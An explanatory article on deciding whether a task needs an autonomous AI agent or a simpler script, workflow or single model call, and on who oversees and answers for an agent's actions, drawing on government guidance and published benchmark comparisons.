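# When to deploy an autonomous AI agent, and who answers for what it does

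## What an AI agent is and what it means to answer for one

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses its own steps and tools to reach a goal, and acts on other systems to do so. A chatbot can only explain how to claim a refund, but an agent with access to the shop's payment system can pay it. Companies and governments use agents to write software, handle enquiries and draft reports.

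An organisation that wants to hand work to an agent first has to settle whether the task needs a system that picks its own steps or whether something simpler would do, and which person will answer for what the agent does. People often talk past each other on both questions, partly because the word "agent" has no agreed meaning. The software developer Simon Willison complained in a note that most people who use the term assume everyone else shares their definition. He was recommending *Building effective agents*, a December 2024 article by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, because it clearly distinguishes workflows from agents. In a workflow, or *fixed workflow*, code that people wrote in advance determines which model calls and tools run, and in what order. In an agent, the model directs that process itself.

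### How an agent works

Anthropic describes agents as typically just language models "using tools based on environmental feedback in a loop". Suppose a customer writes to an online shop that a kettle arrived cracked, and asks for the money back. An ordinary computer program surrounds the model and runs the loop:

1. The program sends the model the goal (resolve this complaint), the shop's instructions, the customer's message and a list of tools. One tool looks up orders, another checks deliveries, another pays refunds and another sends replies.
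2. The model returns a request to use one of these tools, such as the order lookup, with the order number filled in.
3. The program runs the tool and adds the result to the text the model has received so far.
4. The program calls the model again with the longer text, and the model either requests another tool or writes a final answer.

Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the model returns a final answer, asks a person for help or reaches a stopping condition, such as a maximum number of rounds. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency (DTA) describes this cycle as perceiving, reasoning and acting. Many agents also have a memory, a store of notes that the program feeds back to the model in later sessions.

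The model has no direct access to the payment system. It produces a request that the surrounding program carries out, so the organisation can refuse the request or hold it for a person to review first.

### One complaint, handled four ways

A script contains no language model. When a customer picks "item damaged" from a menu, the script checks that the order cost under $50 and is less than 30 days old, then pays the refund and sends a standard email. It treats every such complaint the same way. If the complaint arrives as a rambling letter, the script can only pass it to staff.

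In a single model call, an employee pastes the customer's message into a language model and gets back a draft apology. The employee still looks up the order, decides on the refund and sends the reply, so the model itself changes nothing outside the employee's screen.

A fixed workflow uses code to link such calls. The code has a model classify the message as a refund request, technical question or general enquiry, which Anthropic calls routing. For a refund request, the code then fetches the order, applies the 30-day rule, issues or declines the refund, and has a model write the reply. This workflow can handle the rambling letter. But if the customer bought two kettles, it has no step for finding out which one broke unless a developer foresaw the case.

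The agent gets the goal and the tools, but nobody specifies the order of steps. Its lookup returns two kettles, so it requests the delivery records. Those show that a replacement for one kettle is already on its way, so instead of paying a refund, the agent writes to ask the customer whether the replacement is enough. Another customer with nearly the same complaint may get a different sequence of steps, and an early mistake can affect every step after it.

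### How capable and how common agents are

Agents improved quickly but unevenly during 2026. By October, OpenAI's agents completed 46% of its two- to four-hour research tasks without human help, up from 23% in March, and 35% of four- to eight-hour tasks, up from 13%, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. The rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing the software that serves models to users, and work that looked finished sometimes needed substantial correction. The evaluation nonprofit METR found a similar split between tasks that a computer can check and tasks that take judgement. Its staff judged that none of the evaluations designed by models were useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Use is growing mostly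 in big firms. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026) reports that 40% of respondents to McKinsey's survey from organisations with over $1 billion in revenue said they were scaling agents, up from 27% a year earlier, while smaller organisations stayed at 22%. Trust has not risen steadily with use. In August, 56% of respondents from firms that already deploy autonomous agents said their firms let automated checks alone approve some changes to live systems, or planned to within a year, down from 75% in July, according to *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026). A swing that large in one month may partly reflect who answered.

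### The main guidance documents

Since late 2025 governments and security agencies have published guidance for organisations that deploy agents. None of the five main documents is a law, but their standing differs.

Digital NSW's *AI agent usage and deployment guidance* came first, in October 2025. The New South Wales Department of Customer Service wrote it for state agencies and labels it a non-mandatory guideline, although agencies must still follow the existing policies it lists. It uses the word "agent" more loosely than Anthropic does, counting software that follows rules with limited actions as a simple kind of agent.

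The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), addresses any public or private organisation that deploys agents. IMDA launched it in January and issued version 1.5 in May, after feedback from more than 60 companies. Compliance is voluntary, as Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* explains, but organisations remain legally accountable for their agents' behaviour.

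*Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, published on 1 May 2026, is joint advice from six cyber security agencies in five countries. The Australian Signals Directorate wrote it with the United States' Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and National Security Agency, and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Its recommendations to government, critical infrastructure and industry are not binding.

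The *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, also from May 2026, is likewise guidance, written by Canada's Treasury Board Secretariat for federal departments. Departments must separately work out whether the Directive on Automated Decision-Making applies to their project.

The Australian Government's document is less clear about whom it binds. The DTA published the *Agentic AI addendum to the AI technical standard for Australian Government* on 4 June 2026. It calls the addendum best practice guidance, yet expects agencies that use agentic AI to apply it together with the main standard. *Whole of AI lifecycle*, the addendum's governance part, lists things that "agencies must" do. Under the main standard, an agency must satisfy the required criteria to meet the standard, and "agencies that adopt the standard" are accountable for doing so. The most natural reading is that "must"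 binds agencies that have adopted the standard. It does not bind private companies in general, though government suppliers may need to follow it.

### Action space and autonomy

An agent's *action space* is everything it is technically able to do. Its tools, and its permissions on those tools, set the limits. Its *autonomy* is how far it decides for itself how to proceed, without instruction or approval from a person. IMDA treats these as separate dimensions and illustrates them with a software engineering agent:

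| | Smaller action space | Larger action space |
|---|---|---|
| **Less autonomy** | Sees the list of files but needs approval to read any one of them; cannot write files or use the web | Browses the web and reads and changes files, but only with approval at each step or under a fixed procedure |
| **More autonomy** | Searches and reads any file to diagnose a fault; cannot write files or reach external systems | Browses the web, writes code, runs tests and deploys the result independently |

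Separating scope of action from autonomy is useful because, in IMDA's scheme, a wider scope increases the harm an error can do, while more autonomy makes an error more likely. An organisation can therefore reduce either scope or autonomy without changing the other.

An agent's action space tends to grow beyond what anyone intended. The Government of Canada gives the illustrative case of an agent that drafts replies to clients and routes their cases. The designers meant it only to draft. But in the ticketing system, certain reply and routing actions automatically mark a case as resolved, so during a busy period the agent starts closing tickets, and some clients get incomplete service. Closing tickets was part of the agent's action space even if nobody had listed it. The problem is worse for agents that operate a computer and browser, since they can do nearly anything a person could do at the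 same screen. The usual precaution is *least privilege*, which means giving an agent only the access its task requires.

Actions also differ in *reversibility*, meaning how fully and easily someone can undo their effects. In IMDA's example, an agent can easily move a meeting it booked at the wrong time, but it cannot easily take back an email to an outside party.

An agent given a detailed procedure has less autonomy than one told to use its own judgement. Autonomy also depends on how people oversee the agent. A person may approve every action, only significant ones such as payments, or only critical ones such as deleting a database. Alternatively, they may only observe the agent and audit its actions afterwards. A step at which the agent must stop until a person agrees is an *approval point*.

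The Government of Canada shows autonomy rising through four levels, using the task of scheduling a meeting:

- **Level 1, assistive.** Software suggests available times. A person chooses one and sends the invitations, as existing calendar tools often allow.
- **Level 2, semi-autonomous.** The system proposes a time and drafts the invitation for a person to approve.
- **Level 3, high autonomy.** A person gives a single instruction to arrange a meeting with three colleagues next week. The system books it with the permissions that person has delegated, logs its actions and notifies the person.
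- **Level 4, adaptive autonomy.** The system monitors the participants' availability, proposes or makes changes within defined limits, and refers exceptions to a person.

The largest change comes between levels 2 and 3, where the approval point disappears. At level 4, the system can start work without being asked, for example when a colleague's flight is cancelled. But the levels measure only how much a person leaves to the software, not whether a language model chooses the steps. A developer could build a crude level 4 scheduler as a script that moves the meeting to the next time everyone is free, so wanting high autonomy does not by itself mean that the task needs an agent.

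### Doing the work, overseeing it, answering for it and being liable

When an agent makes a mistake, the question "who was responsible?" can mean several things. Suppose the shop lets its agent pay refunds of up to $100 and requires a supervisor's approval above that. The agent proposes a $400 refund to the wrong customer, in an email that also contains the right customer's home address, and the supervisor clicks approve.

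The agent did the work. The supervisor was in charge of *oversight*, which means watching, approving, correcting or stopping the agent. The head of customer service is the *accountable owner*, the one named person who must explain and answer for the agent's actions and who has the power to change or stop it. The customer whose address leaked may have a legal claim against the shop as a company. *Liability* is a legal duty to compensate for harm or bear a penalty. Depending on the law and the contract, it may fall on the *deployer*, the organisation that puts the agent to work (here the shop), or on the *provider*, the organisation that builds or sells the model or the agent.

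Official usage supports most of these distinctions, though sometimes in different words. The DTA says that agents carry out responsibilities while a human is accountable for their decisions, and it treats oversight as a separate criterion. The Government of Canada holds the named owner accountable even for steps the agent took alone, provided the agent's permissions covered them. In Conventus Law's account of Singapore, "legally accountable" means something closer to "liable" as used above.

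Oversight is worth distinguishing from accountability because people who review a machine's proposals all day are prone to *automation bias*, the tendency to accept what an automated system proposes without enough checking. If the shop's supervisor has 300 refunds to approve in a shift, the supervisor answers for a careless approval. The head of customer service, who has the power to change the arrangement, answers for whether anyone could have checked 300 refunds properly.

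The professional services firm PwC divides the roles similarly in Singapore, according to a case study in IMDA's framework. Three agents draft research and analysis sections for internal reports. Subject specialists review and approve the drafts, an internal team called the AI Factory builds and monitors the system, and a risk team advises on controls. The "use case owner" remains accountable for responsible use and for ensuring suitable human oversight. The case study shows that a large firm can put such a division in writing, but it offers no evidence of how well the division works when something goes wrong.

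An action is harder to trace to a person when agents delegate to other agents. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners point out that some systems can create sub-agents for parts of a task. The *delegation chain* runs from the person who gave an instruction, through agents and sub-agents, to the action taken. In a long chain, the agent that pays a refund may have received only another agent's summary of the complaint. The Government of Canada therefore holds an agent's owner accountable for any sub-agents the agent uses.

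No arrangement of roles removes every error. Even with a $100 limit, a supervisor and a careful owner, the shop will sometimes refund the wrong person. The risk that remains after limits and safeguards are in place is called *residual risk*. Someone with the authority to accept it has to do so or refuse the deployment.

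## Deciding whether a task needs an agent

In December 2024 Anthropic advised developers to find "the simplest solution possible" and add complexity only when they need it, which might mean building no agent at all. Later guidance from other companies and security agencies mostly agrees. Taken together, the advice gives a series of options, from simplest to most complex: drop the process, write a script, make one model call, build a fixed workflow, use one agent, or use several. An organisation should choose a more complex option only when it can point to real cases that the simpler one handles badly.

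### The ladder

Dropping a process makes sense when it no longer serves anyone. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners suggest considering this for repetitive tasks, because "reducing or eliminating low-value processes" may carry less risk than using an agent. If nobody reads a weekly report, an agent that writes it in a tenth of the time still wastes money. Unless a law requires the report, the manager can stop it for a month and see whether anyone objects. If someone has a good reason to object, the report has to stay.

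A script suits structured input and fixed rules, and it costs little to run. Schulz, Buchaim and colleagues found in *Performance, Scalability and Maintenance* (2026) that a script that fetched medical reports from one stable website was about 13 times faster than an agent and six times cheaper. The signs that a script has failed are a steady stream of inputs it cannot read and rules that change faster than developers can update the script. A single breakdown is not enough, since a developer may fix it in an hour.

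A single model call helps when the hard part of a task is reading or writing, such as summarising a long letter or drafting a reply. Anthropic wrote in 2024 that one call is usually enough for many applications if developers supply relevant documents and a few worked examples. One call is no longer enough when a single prompt has to do several jobs and the model does some of them badly, or when staff spend their day copying the model's answers from one system to another.

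A fixed workflow suits tasks that divide cleanly into known steps. Routing the shop's complaints is one pattern, and Anthropic describes others. In one, a model call writes an outline, code checks it against set criteria, and another call writes the document. In another, several calls look for security holes in the same software, each with a different prompt. A workflow has failed when more and more cases fit none of its branches, or when the work keeps returning unexpectedly to earlier stages. Anthropic's *Building Effective AI Agents*, a later and longer guide for businesses, advises against sequential workflows for work that needs backtracking.

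A single agent suits open-ended problems where nobody can predict the number of steps. Anthropic adds that the organisation must have some trust in the model's decisions, and that the agent needs real feedback at each step, such as a test result, to judge its progress. If each step is right 98% of the time and nothing catches the mistakes, all 20 steps of a run will be right only about 67% of the time. In its longer guide, Anthropic warns against relying on a single agent when every answer must be perfect on the first try, and suggests several agents for the highest accuracy. But where a rule determines the correct answer, code that applies the rule is cheaper and more reliable.

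One agent may no longer be enough if it has 15 to 20 tools or more, or if its work gets worse as its context (the text the model receives) fills up, according to Anthropic's *When to use multi-agent systems (and when not to)* (January 2026). OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* notes that some systems manage more than 15 distinct tools while others struggle with fewer than 10 overlapping ones. Developers can try clearer tool names and descriptions before they split the work among several agents.

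In Anthropic's experience, several agents do better than one when a subtask would fill the context with irrelevant material, when independent parts of the work can run side by side, or when parts need different tools or conflicting instructions. Anthropic's internal research found that multi-agent systems outperformed single agents by 90.2% on tasks that involved pursuing several independent directions at once. They are also more expensive, because providers charge for each token, the unit of text a model processes. Anthropic reported in January 2026 that several agents typically use 3 to 10 times as many tokens as one, while its longer guide gives a figure of 10 to 15 times. Some teams spent months on a multi-agent system and then found that better instructions for a single agent worked as well. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) notes that others choose a design because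 it sounds sophisticated. If the agents use more tokens coordinating than working, the organisation should go back to a single agent.

### Writing the steps down before the case arrives

The choice between a fixed workflow and an agent usually depends on whether someone can write down the steps before seeing the case. The steps may include branches for details that aren't known in advance, such as "if the invoice is over $5,000, send it to the finance director".

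A company might receive 20,000 invoices a month through a supplier website, which records the supplier, the amount and the order number. A script looks up each order. It sends invoices without a matching order to the purchasing team, and the rest to a team leader or the finance director, depending on the amount. After five days without an answer, it sends a reminder. An experienced clerk could write these rules on one page, so the company needs only the script rather than an agent.

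In fault diagnosis, the later steps depend on what the earlier ones find. Suppose a small online shop goes down about twice a month, each time for a new reason. The engineer starts with the error messages. If they point to a slow database, the engineer looks for the slow query. If that query was fast yesterday, the engineer checks what changed overnight and may find a software update, a full disk or a supplier's outage. Someone could write down only the first few checks beforehand. Anthropic names incident response as work whose exact steps nobody can set in advance.

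For less obvious tasks, a manager can take 30 recent cases, including some odd ones, and ask the people who handled them to write a single procedure, then try it on 30 other cases. If the procedure handles 28 and staff can deal with the other two, a fixed workflow is enough. If nearly every new case needs a new branch, the task may well need an agent. Running an agent for a while can also help find the procedure. If its logs show the same steps in almost every run, developers can turn those steps into code.

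Messy input is a weaker reason to use an agent than it seems, because a model call can extract the supplier name, amount and order number from a rambling email, and a script can do the rest.

### What AI companies advise

OpenAI's guide dates from April 2025, according to BABL AI's *OpenAI Releases Practical Guide to Building LLM Agents for Real-World Workflows* (2025). OpenAI tells teams to look for work that has resisted automation, and gives three criteria:

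- **Complex decisions** that take judgement or involve exceptions, such as approving refunds.
- **Rules that are hard to maintain** because they have become so extensive and intricate, as in security reviews of vendors.
- **Heavy reliance on unstructured data**, as in processing a home insurance claim.

If a project does not clearly meet these criteria, "a deterministic solution may suffice". The criteria are looser than the test of whether anyone can write the steps down in advance, because a fixed workflow that calls a model could also read the insurance claim or judge whether a refund is reasonable. The criterion about rules comes closest to that test, because if nobody can keep a rulebook up to date, that is good evidence that nobody can write the steps in advance.

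In 2024 Anthropic told developers to start with simple prompts. Its later, longer guide tells businesses to start with single agents, and recommends them even for processing documents under clear business rules. IBM gives nearly the opposite advice to users of watsonx Orchestrate, its product for building agents and workflows. In IBM's view, the most common mistake is to have an agent enforce business rules or run a process with predetermined steps. Such a system appears to work in testing, then skips a mandatory step in production without raising an error.

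IBM has the better argument where the rules are clear. A model will probably follow a rule in its prompt, but correct code applies the rule every time. IBM also reports that leading models are only 70–80% accurate when several constraints apply at once. Newer models may do much better, but a company that must check every payment over $5,000 has little reason to leave the check to a model.

Anthropic and OpenAI earn more when customers use more tokens. Their advice to avoid unnecessary agents goes against that interest, which makes it more credible than their customers' success stories.

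### Government criteria

The Government of Canada tells departments to consider agentic AI only when four conditions hold:

- The intended outcomes are clear and defined.
- The boundaries of the agent's decisions are explicit.
- The department has clearly defined and designated accountability.
- It can test, monitor and manage the risks across the system's life cycle.

These conditions show whether a department is ready for an agent but not whether it needs one, since the invoice script would meet all four. The Canadian guide covers need separately, in a planning question about whether an agent is the best way to address the problem.

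Canada also expects agents to add the most value on tasks that are repeatable, time-consuming and verifiable. Repeatable tasks can still involve the unpredictable work that suits agents, because the goal can stay the same while the steps vary. For example, a department may check thousands of grant applications against the same requirements but have to look for missing evidence in a different place each time. If the steps are also the same each time, a script or workflow is enough.

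A task that needs flexible judgement is not necessarily suitable for an agent. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say that organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. If no script or workflow can handle a sensitive task, it may be best to leave it with a person.

Digital NSW compares three kinds of tool in a table. The first column includes robotic process automation (RPA), software that imitates a user's clicks and typing. An API is a connection that lets one program use another.

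| | Traditional automation (scripts, RPA, workflow) | Personal chat assistant | Autonomous AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Task pattern** | Fixed, repeatable steps based on rules | A person leads, with faster drafting, coding or lookup | Workflow branches or data shifts, and the system must decide the next steps |
| **Data volatility** | Stable data; APIs rarely change | Moderate; the user reviews output | High, with live feeds and multiple sources |
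| **Human role** | Designs rules and reviews exceptions | Makes decisions and gives approvals | Sets goals and guardrails, and oversees the agent |
| **Governance load** | Low; standard change control | Medium; monitoring of prompts and outputs | High; live monitoring, bias checks and shut-off triggers |
| **Source of return** | Fewer manual steps and lower licensing costs | More productive knowledge workers | End-to-end automation of complex, high-volume, dynamic work |
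| **Risk if misapplied** | Breaks if rules change, and staff must fix it | Wrong answers if nobody checks | Incorrect actions or unexpected costs if guardrails fail |
| **"Compounding intelligence"** | Static data repository | Improves through retraining and past data | Learns from real-world use |
| **Example** | Invoice routing by fixed rules | Legal co-pilot used by an expert | Public enquiry agent, then data retrieval agent, then a person, then response agent |

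The table has no column for a fixed workflow that calls a language model, which is often the best choice when the input is messy but the steps are known. The example in the agent column may itself be such a workflow, because its agents and human reviewer appear to act in a set order that developers could probably write in code.

### Why counting ticks can mislead

Digital NSW also provides a ten-item screening checklist. The agency says that the more items are ticked, the stronger the case for an autonomous agent. It advises agencies that tick few to consider simpler automation or a chatbot. The guidance sets no threshold and gives every item equal weight.

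The table below applies the checklist to the two examples. The third column, which is not part of the checklist, gives an interpretation of what each tick shows.

| Item | Tick it when | What a tick mainly shows | Invoice routing | Fault diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-step reasoning | Each decision's result determines the next step | Need for an agent, unless people know all the branches | ✓ | ✓ |
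| Dynamic data sources | Decisions use real-time data and need instant responses | Need for live connections | ✓ | ✓ |
| Large-scale information retrieval | The data is too vast and fragmented to review manually | Need for search | | |
| Unstructured input | Free text, speech or documents need interpretation | Need for a language model | | ✓ |
| Complex or unpredictable paths | The process changes with user input, events or context | Need for an agent | | ✓ |
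| Defined autonomy | The process runs within clear boundaries with little or no human intervention | Suitability for any automation | ✓ | |
| Proactive behaviour | The system should ask questions, make suggestions or follow up without prompts | Need for an agent, unless a timer would do | ✓ | |
| Clear, measurable KPIs (performance targets) | Success is quantifiable, such as halving cycle time | Measurability | ✓ | |
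| High volume or high effort | The task is frequent and labour-intensive | Value | ✓ | |
| Role-segmented collaboration | Several specialists take part, with built-in checks | Need for coordination | ✓ | |
| **Total** | | | **7** | **4** |

Invoice routing scores seven, although a script can do it without a language model. It gets a tick for dynamic data because the website immediately shows suppliers whether an invoice matches an open order, and one for proactive behaviour because of the automatic reminder. A very literal reader might also tick "complex or unpredictable paths", since the route depends on the amount.

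Fault diagnosis scores only four. The shop has few faults, small logs and one engineer, who approves every repair, and the faults differ so much that an average repair time would be of little use. A stricter reader could leave multi-step reasoning, dynamic data and proactive behaviour unticked for invoice routing. Invoice routing would then also score four, so the count still wouldn't separate the two tasks.

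An agency can avoid the mistake by first asking whether the task's path is unpredictable. If someone can write down the steps, the task doesn't need an agent, however many other boxes it ticks. Volume and effort then help the agency judge whether any kind of automation is worth paying for, and measurable targets let it tell whether the automation works. Digital NSW's comparison table puts invoice routing under traditional automation, but an agency may already have chosen an agent by the time it reaches the table. The checklist is step 1 of the guidance, and the table comes after the checklists for pilots and production.

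### The case for starting with an agent

Some developers would skip the ladder and start with an agent, because a capable general agent may need only a page of instructions, while a hand-built workflow can take weeks to design and test. Digital NSW itself notes that an agency can technically deploy an agent "in minutes". In *Are LLM Agents the New RPA?* (2025), Průcha, Matoušková and Strnad needed about 240 minutes to build a script for an invoice-reading task and about 15 to instruct an agent. The script succeeded in all ten runs and the agent in six, but the agent used a 2025 model, and agents have improved a good deal since then. OpenAI also says that tools that require developers to define every branch and loop in advance become cumbersome as workflows get more complex.

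Agents may also cope better with change than scripts do. When a website gets a new layout, a script usually stops and someone has to repair it, whereas an agent may find the new button and carry on. But an agent can also make a mistake without stopping. If the new layout shows a total before tax, the agent may enter that as the amount due, and nobody may notice for weeks. When the company changes its own rules, someone still has to update the agent's instructions. That is quicker than changing code, but the company then has to test whether the agent follows the new instructions.

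Language models have also made scripts and workflows quicker to build. Schulz and colleagues describe earlier work in which Posedaru and colleagues had a language model write functions for extracting data from web pages. The functions could then run locally, which reduced token use. So a team that wants to save time on set-up should also consider having a model write the script.

Starting with an agent makes sense if it is accurate enough on representative cases, its mistakes are cheap to correct, and its savings on set-up and updates outweigh its higher running costs. Suppose an agent costs $3,000 less to set up than a workflow and saves $500 on each of four rule changes a year, but costs 30 cents more per case, including checks and corrections. It saves $5,000 in the first year before running costs, which makes it cheaper for up to about 16,700 cases that year. A team with 2,000 unusual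 requests a year should choose the agent, but the company with 20,000 invoices a month would pass the limit in its first month. If the difference fell to 5 cents per case, the limit would rise to 100,000 cases, so organisations should redo the calculation as prices fall.

### Putting one agent step inside fixed code

Many tasks are predictable except at one step. Developers can use an agent for that step and write the rest in code, as IBM recommends. Many established workflow platforms now let customers insert a block that calls an agent, according to *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent System* (2026).

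Suppose that 600 of the company's 20,000 monthly invoices match no order. The company could handle them like this:

1. The script checks every invoice and routes the 19,400 that match an order.
2. For each of the others, it starts an agent that can read orders, delivery notes and emails from suppliers, but cannot change anything.
3. The agent looks for the cause, such as a mistyped order number or a delivery in two parts. It returns a proposed order number and a reason in a set format.
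4. Code checks that the order exists, belongs to that supplier and has enough left unpaid to cover the invoice.
5. If the checks pass, code sends the invoice to the usual approver. Otherwise it goes to the purchasing team.

The agent decides how to investigate, but it cannot skip the approval, because it doesn't control that step.

Agents can be unreliable even at short, fixed sequences of steps. *A Practical Guide for Designing, Developing, and Deploying Production-Grade Agentic AI Workflows* (2025) describes an agent with two tools, one for extracting the text of a web page and one for publishing it. The agent often used only one tool, used them in the wrong order, or used neither, especially when the input was long. The developers replaced it with two agents that had one tool each.

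A project on simulating debris flows went further by putting the simulation in code and using agents only to prepare the inputs and process the results. *Agentic AI for Particle-Based Simulation* (2026) explains that the simulation stage always needs the same commands in the same order, and an agent would have to work out that order again on every run. Even the agent that Schulz and colleagues compared with a script relied partly on ordinary code. The model navigated the website, while the code filtered the medical exams by date and keyword, saved the reports and removed duplicates.

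An agent can also call a fixed workflow as one of its tools. The shop's agent could talk to the customer and decide that a refund seems right, but the refund tool would apply the 30-day rule and the $100 limit itself. IBM treats this as the default when requests are varied or unstructured. It warns that the agent adds two to five seconds or more before the workflow starts, and may reword the details it passes on. If the request arrives as a completed form, the program can call the workflow directly.

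## Measuring an agent against simpler alternatives

An agent is worth having if it handles an organisation's own cases better or more cheaply than the next simplest option, once the costs of its mistakes and of people's time are included. Published experiments can't settle that for a particular organisation, because results vary a good deal from task to task. They do give some idea of what to expect and show how easily a careless test can lead to the wrong choice.

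### Fixed workflows against an agent on 19 tasks

The broadest comparison comes from Kumar, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Construct Practical Agentic Systems*. Over about six weeks the researchers, most of them current or future master's students, built and tuned several systems for each of 19 tasks. All the systems used the same language model, DeepSeek-V3.1. Three of them matter most here:

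- A fixed workflow, written by hand in Python.
- An agent that used the workflow's tools in a ReAct loop (reason, act, repeat).
- A tuned prompt without tools, which usually needed only one model call.

Some of the tools were model calls given only part of the case. The researchers tuned the workflows on practice cases, then scored every system on cases they had held back. The table gives the percentage correct, averaged across tasks where a benchmark has several.

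| Benchmark (number of tasks) | Example of a task | Workflow | Agent | Tuned prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIG-Bench Hard (4) | Work out a date from a description | 66 | 72 | 83 |
| FinQA (1) | Calculate a figure from a company's accounts | 75 | 32 | 57 |
| MedAgentBench (1) | Look up vital signs and order tests in patient records | 87 | 69 | 0 |
| MedCalc (2) | Compute a medical score | 66 | 65 | 74 |
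| MuSR (3) | Identify a murderer from alibis and motives | 62 | 49 | 47 |
| Natural Plan (3) | Plan a trip through several cities | 40 | 28 | 34 |
| RuleArena (3) | Work out an airline's baggage fees | 70 | 54 | 58 |
| TabMWP (1) | Solve an arithmetic problem using a table | 90 | 97 | 96 |
| τ-bench retail (1) | Handle requests from a shop's customers | 52 | 56 | 11 |
| **All 19 tasks** | | **64** | **56** | **56** |

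The agent was also the most expensive. A hundred cases cost $1.66 on average with the agent, $0.70 with the workflow and $0.46 with the tuned prompt. On FinQA the agent cost about eight times as much as the workflow and got fewer than half as many answers right. Part of the tuned prompt's score came from instructions that suggested a procedure. Without them it averaged 50%, and an untuned default prompt averaged 47%.

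The comparison is a little unfair to the agent. A person had spent weeks refining each workflow, whereas the agent received the workflow's tools and a default prompt, and its tool calls often failed. On eight of the tasks, Kumar and colleagues also had a model create new tools from records of earlier runs. With those tools, the agent's average accuracy rose from 44% to 54%, close to the hand-built workflow's 55%. But its cost rose from $1.15 to $11.17 per hundred cases, compared with $0.49 for the workflow.

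The researchers also had Gemini 3.1 Pro write and revise the workflows. The best version averaged 76% on the same eight tasks and cost $0.73 per hundred cases. That score is somewhat inflated because it comes from the revision round that did best on the evaluation cases. For trip planning and meeting scheduling, though, the model wrote ordinary programs that solved every evaluation case without calling a language model. The hand-built workflows had solved 21% and 37%, respectively. A team that compares only an agent and a workflow could easily miss that a script would outperform both.

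DeepSeek has since released its V4 models, and newer models probably make fewer mistakes when calling tools. The cost gap is likely to last longer than the accuracy gap, because an agent sends the model a growing record of its work each round.

### Giving a model the whole procedure

A workflow can also do worse than a model that follows the same procedure by itself. Dennis, Diamond and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Prompting Obsoletes Agent Orchestration for Procedural Tasks*, drew flowcharts for booking travel (14 steps), helping Zoom users (14 steps) and processing insurance claims (55 steps).

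In the orchestrated version, a popular framework called LangGraph tracked the current step and gave the model only that step's instructions. At each junction it made an extra model call to choose the branch. In the plain version, the model received the entire flowchart at the start and ran the conversation itself. Both versions used Claude Sonnet 4.5. Another Claude model played the customer, and a Claude judge scored 200 conversations for each version of each task. A conversation counted as a failure if it scored 3 or less out of 5 for completing the procedure.

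| Task | Failures, plain | Failures, orchestrated | Cost per conversation, plain | Cost per conversation, orchestrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel booking | 11.5% | 24% | $0.103 | $0.077 |
| Zoom support | 0.5% | 9% | $0.076 | $0.054 |
| Insurance claims | 5% | 17% | $0.223 | $0.174 |

The plain version cost about 5 cents more per insurance conversation and avoided 12 failures in every hundred, so each avoided failure cost about 41 cents, which few businesses would refuse to pay.

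A Claude judge might be biased toward Claude's unconstrained writing, so the researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 score all 1,200 conversations again. The plain version still led on completing the procedure, using the customer's information correctly and staying consistent. Its lead on sounding natural almost disappeared, which suggests that the Claude judge was biased on that measure.

The two experiments tested different kinds of workflow, which may explain why their results seem to contradict each other. Kumar and colleagues could put calculations and database queries into code. The conversations in the flowchart experiment involved no real tools, and many of the orchestrator's failures began when a model call chose the wrong branch. That experiment also had no database recording whether a mandatory check had taken place, so it doesn't rule out the risk IBM warned about, that a model in charge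 of a process may silently skip a required step.

The claim that prompting makes orchestration obsolete also looks too strong given the results of a companion paper, *Compiling Agentic Workflows into LLM Weights* (Dennis, Patil and colleagues, 2026). It tested a different orchestrator with a model roughly 70 times smaller. That system failed on only 4.5% of travel conversations, against 24% for LangGraph with Claude, so orchestration evidently doesn't have to fail a quarter of the time. The smaller system's average score for completing the procedure was lower, though (3.93 against 4.17), so its performance was consistent but mediocre.

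The companion paper is mainly about training small models on the procedure itself, so that they need neither a flowchart in the prompt nor an orchestrator. These models failed on 5.5% of travel conversations, 11% of Zoom conversations and 9% of insurance conversations. They cost 128 to 462 times less per conversation than Claude with the full flowchart. This approach makes sense mainly at high volume, because it requires generating thousands of practice conversations first and retraining the model for 30 to 50 minutes whenever the procedure changes.

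Anthropic has replaced Claude Sonnet 4.5 since these experiments. If newer models follow long procedures better, the plain version has probably improved more than the orchestrated one.

### One agent against several

Comparing one agent fairly with several is hard because a single agent might also improve if it could use as many tokens. Anthropic found internally that multi-agent systems performed better, but that finding does not show how much of the gain came from their larger token budget.

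*CB-Orchestrator* (Sun, Shang and colleagues, 2026) reports a more controlled comparison, though its single-model methods are prompts, not agents with tools. Every method used GPT-4o-mini on four sets of mathematics and programming problems. One plain prompt solved 73.2% on average, and a majority vote over several answers from the same model solved 74.4%. Four hand-designed multi-agent systems solved between 74.3% and 76.6%. The lowest-scoring of these, in which models debated the answer, did no better than the vote.

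Scores for automatically designed systems ranged more widely, from 70.4% to 79.8%. The researchers' own system, which picks a workflow for each question, scored 81.4%. On these problems, matching the method to the question helped more than adding agents.

GPT-4o-mini dates from 2024, and many models have overtaken it. The problems were also too short to fill an agent's context, so they didn't cover the cases where Anthropic expects multiple agents to help. There is less evidence on long tasks. Dennis and colleagues cite evidence that developers can often turn a multi-agent system into an equivalent single agent that uses fewer tokens and responds faster. An organisation that wants several agents should at least test one agent with the same tools and token budget.

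### Where agents win

The agent beat the hand-built workflow on seven of the 19 tasks that Kumar and colleagues tested, mostly by small margins. On τ-bench retail, it scored 56% against the workflow's 52%, a difference of about two conversations out of 54. Its clearest leads were on working out dates (93% against 84%), answering questions about a table of penguins (72% against 63%) and arithmetic with tables (97% against 90%).

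A tuned prompt without tools scored 98% on the penguin task. The agent beat both the workflow and the tuned prompt on only four tasks, and it led the runner-up by more than four points only on the date task. The penguin result is a good reason to include a single prompt in any test, because an agent can beat a workflow on a task that needs only a prompt.

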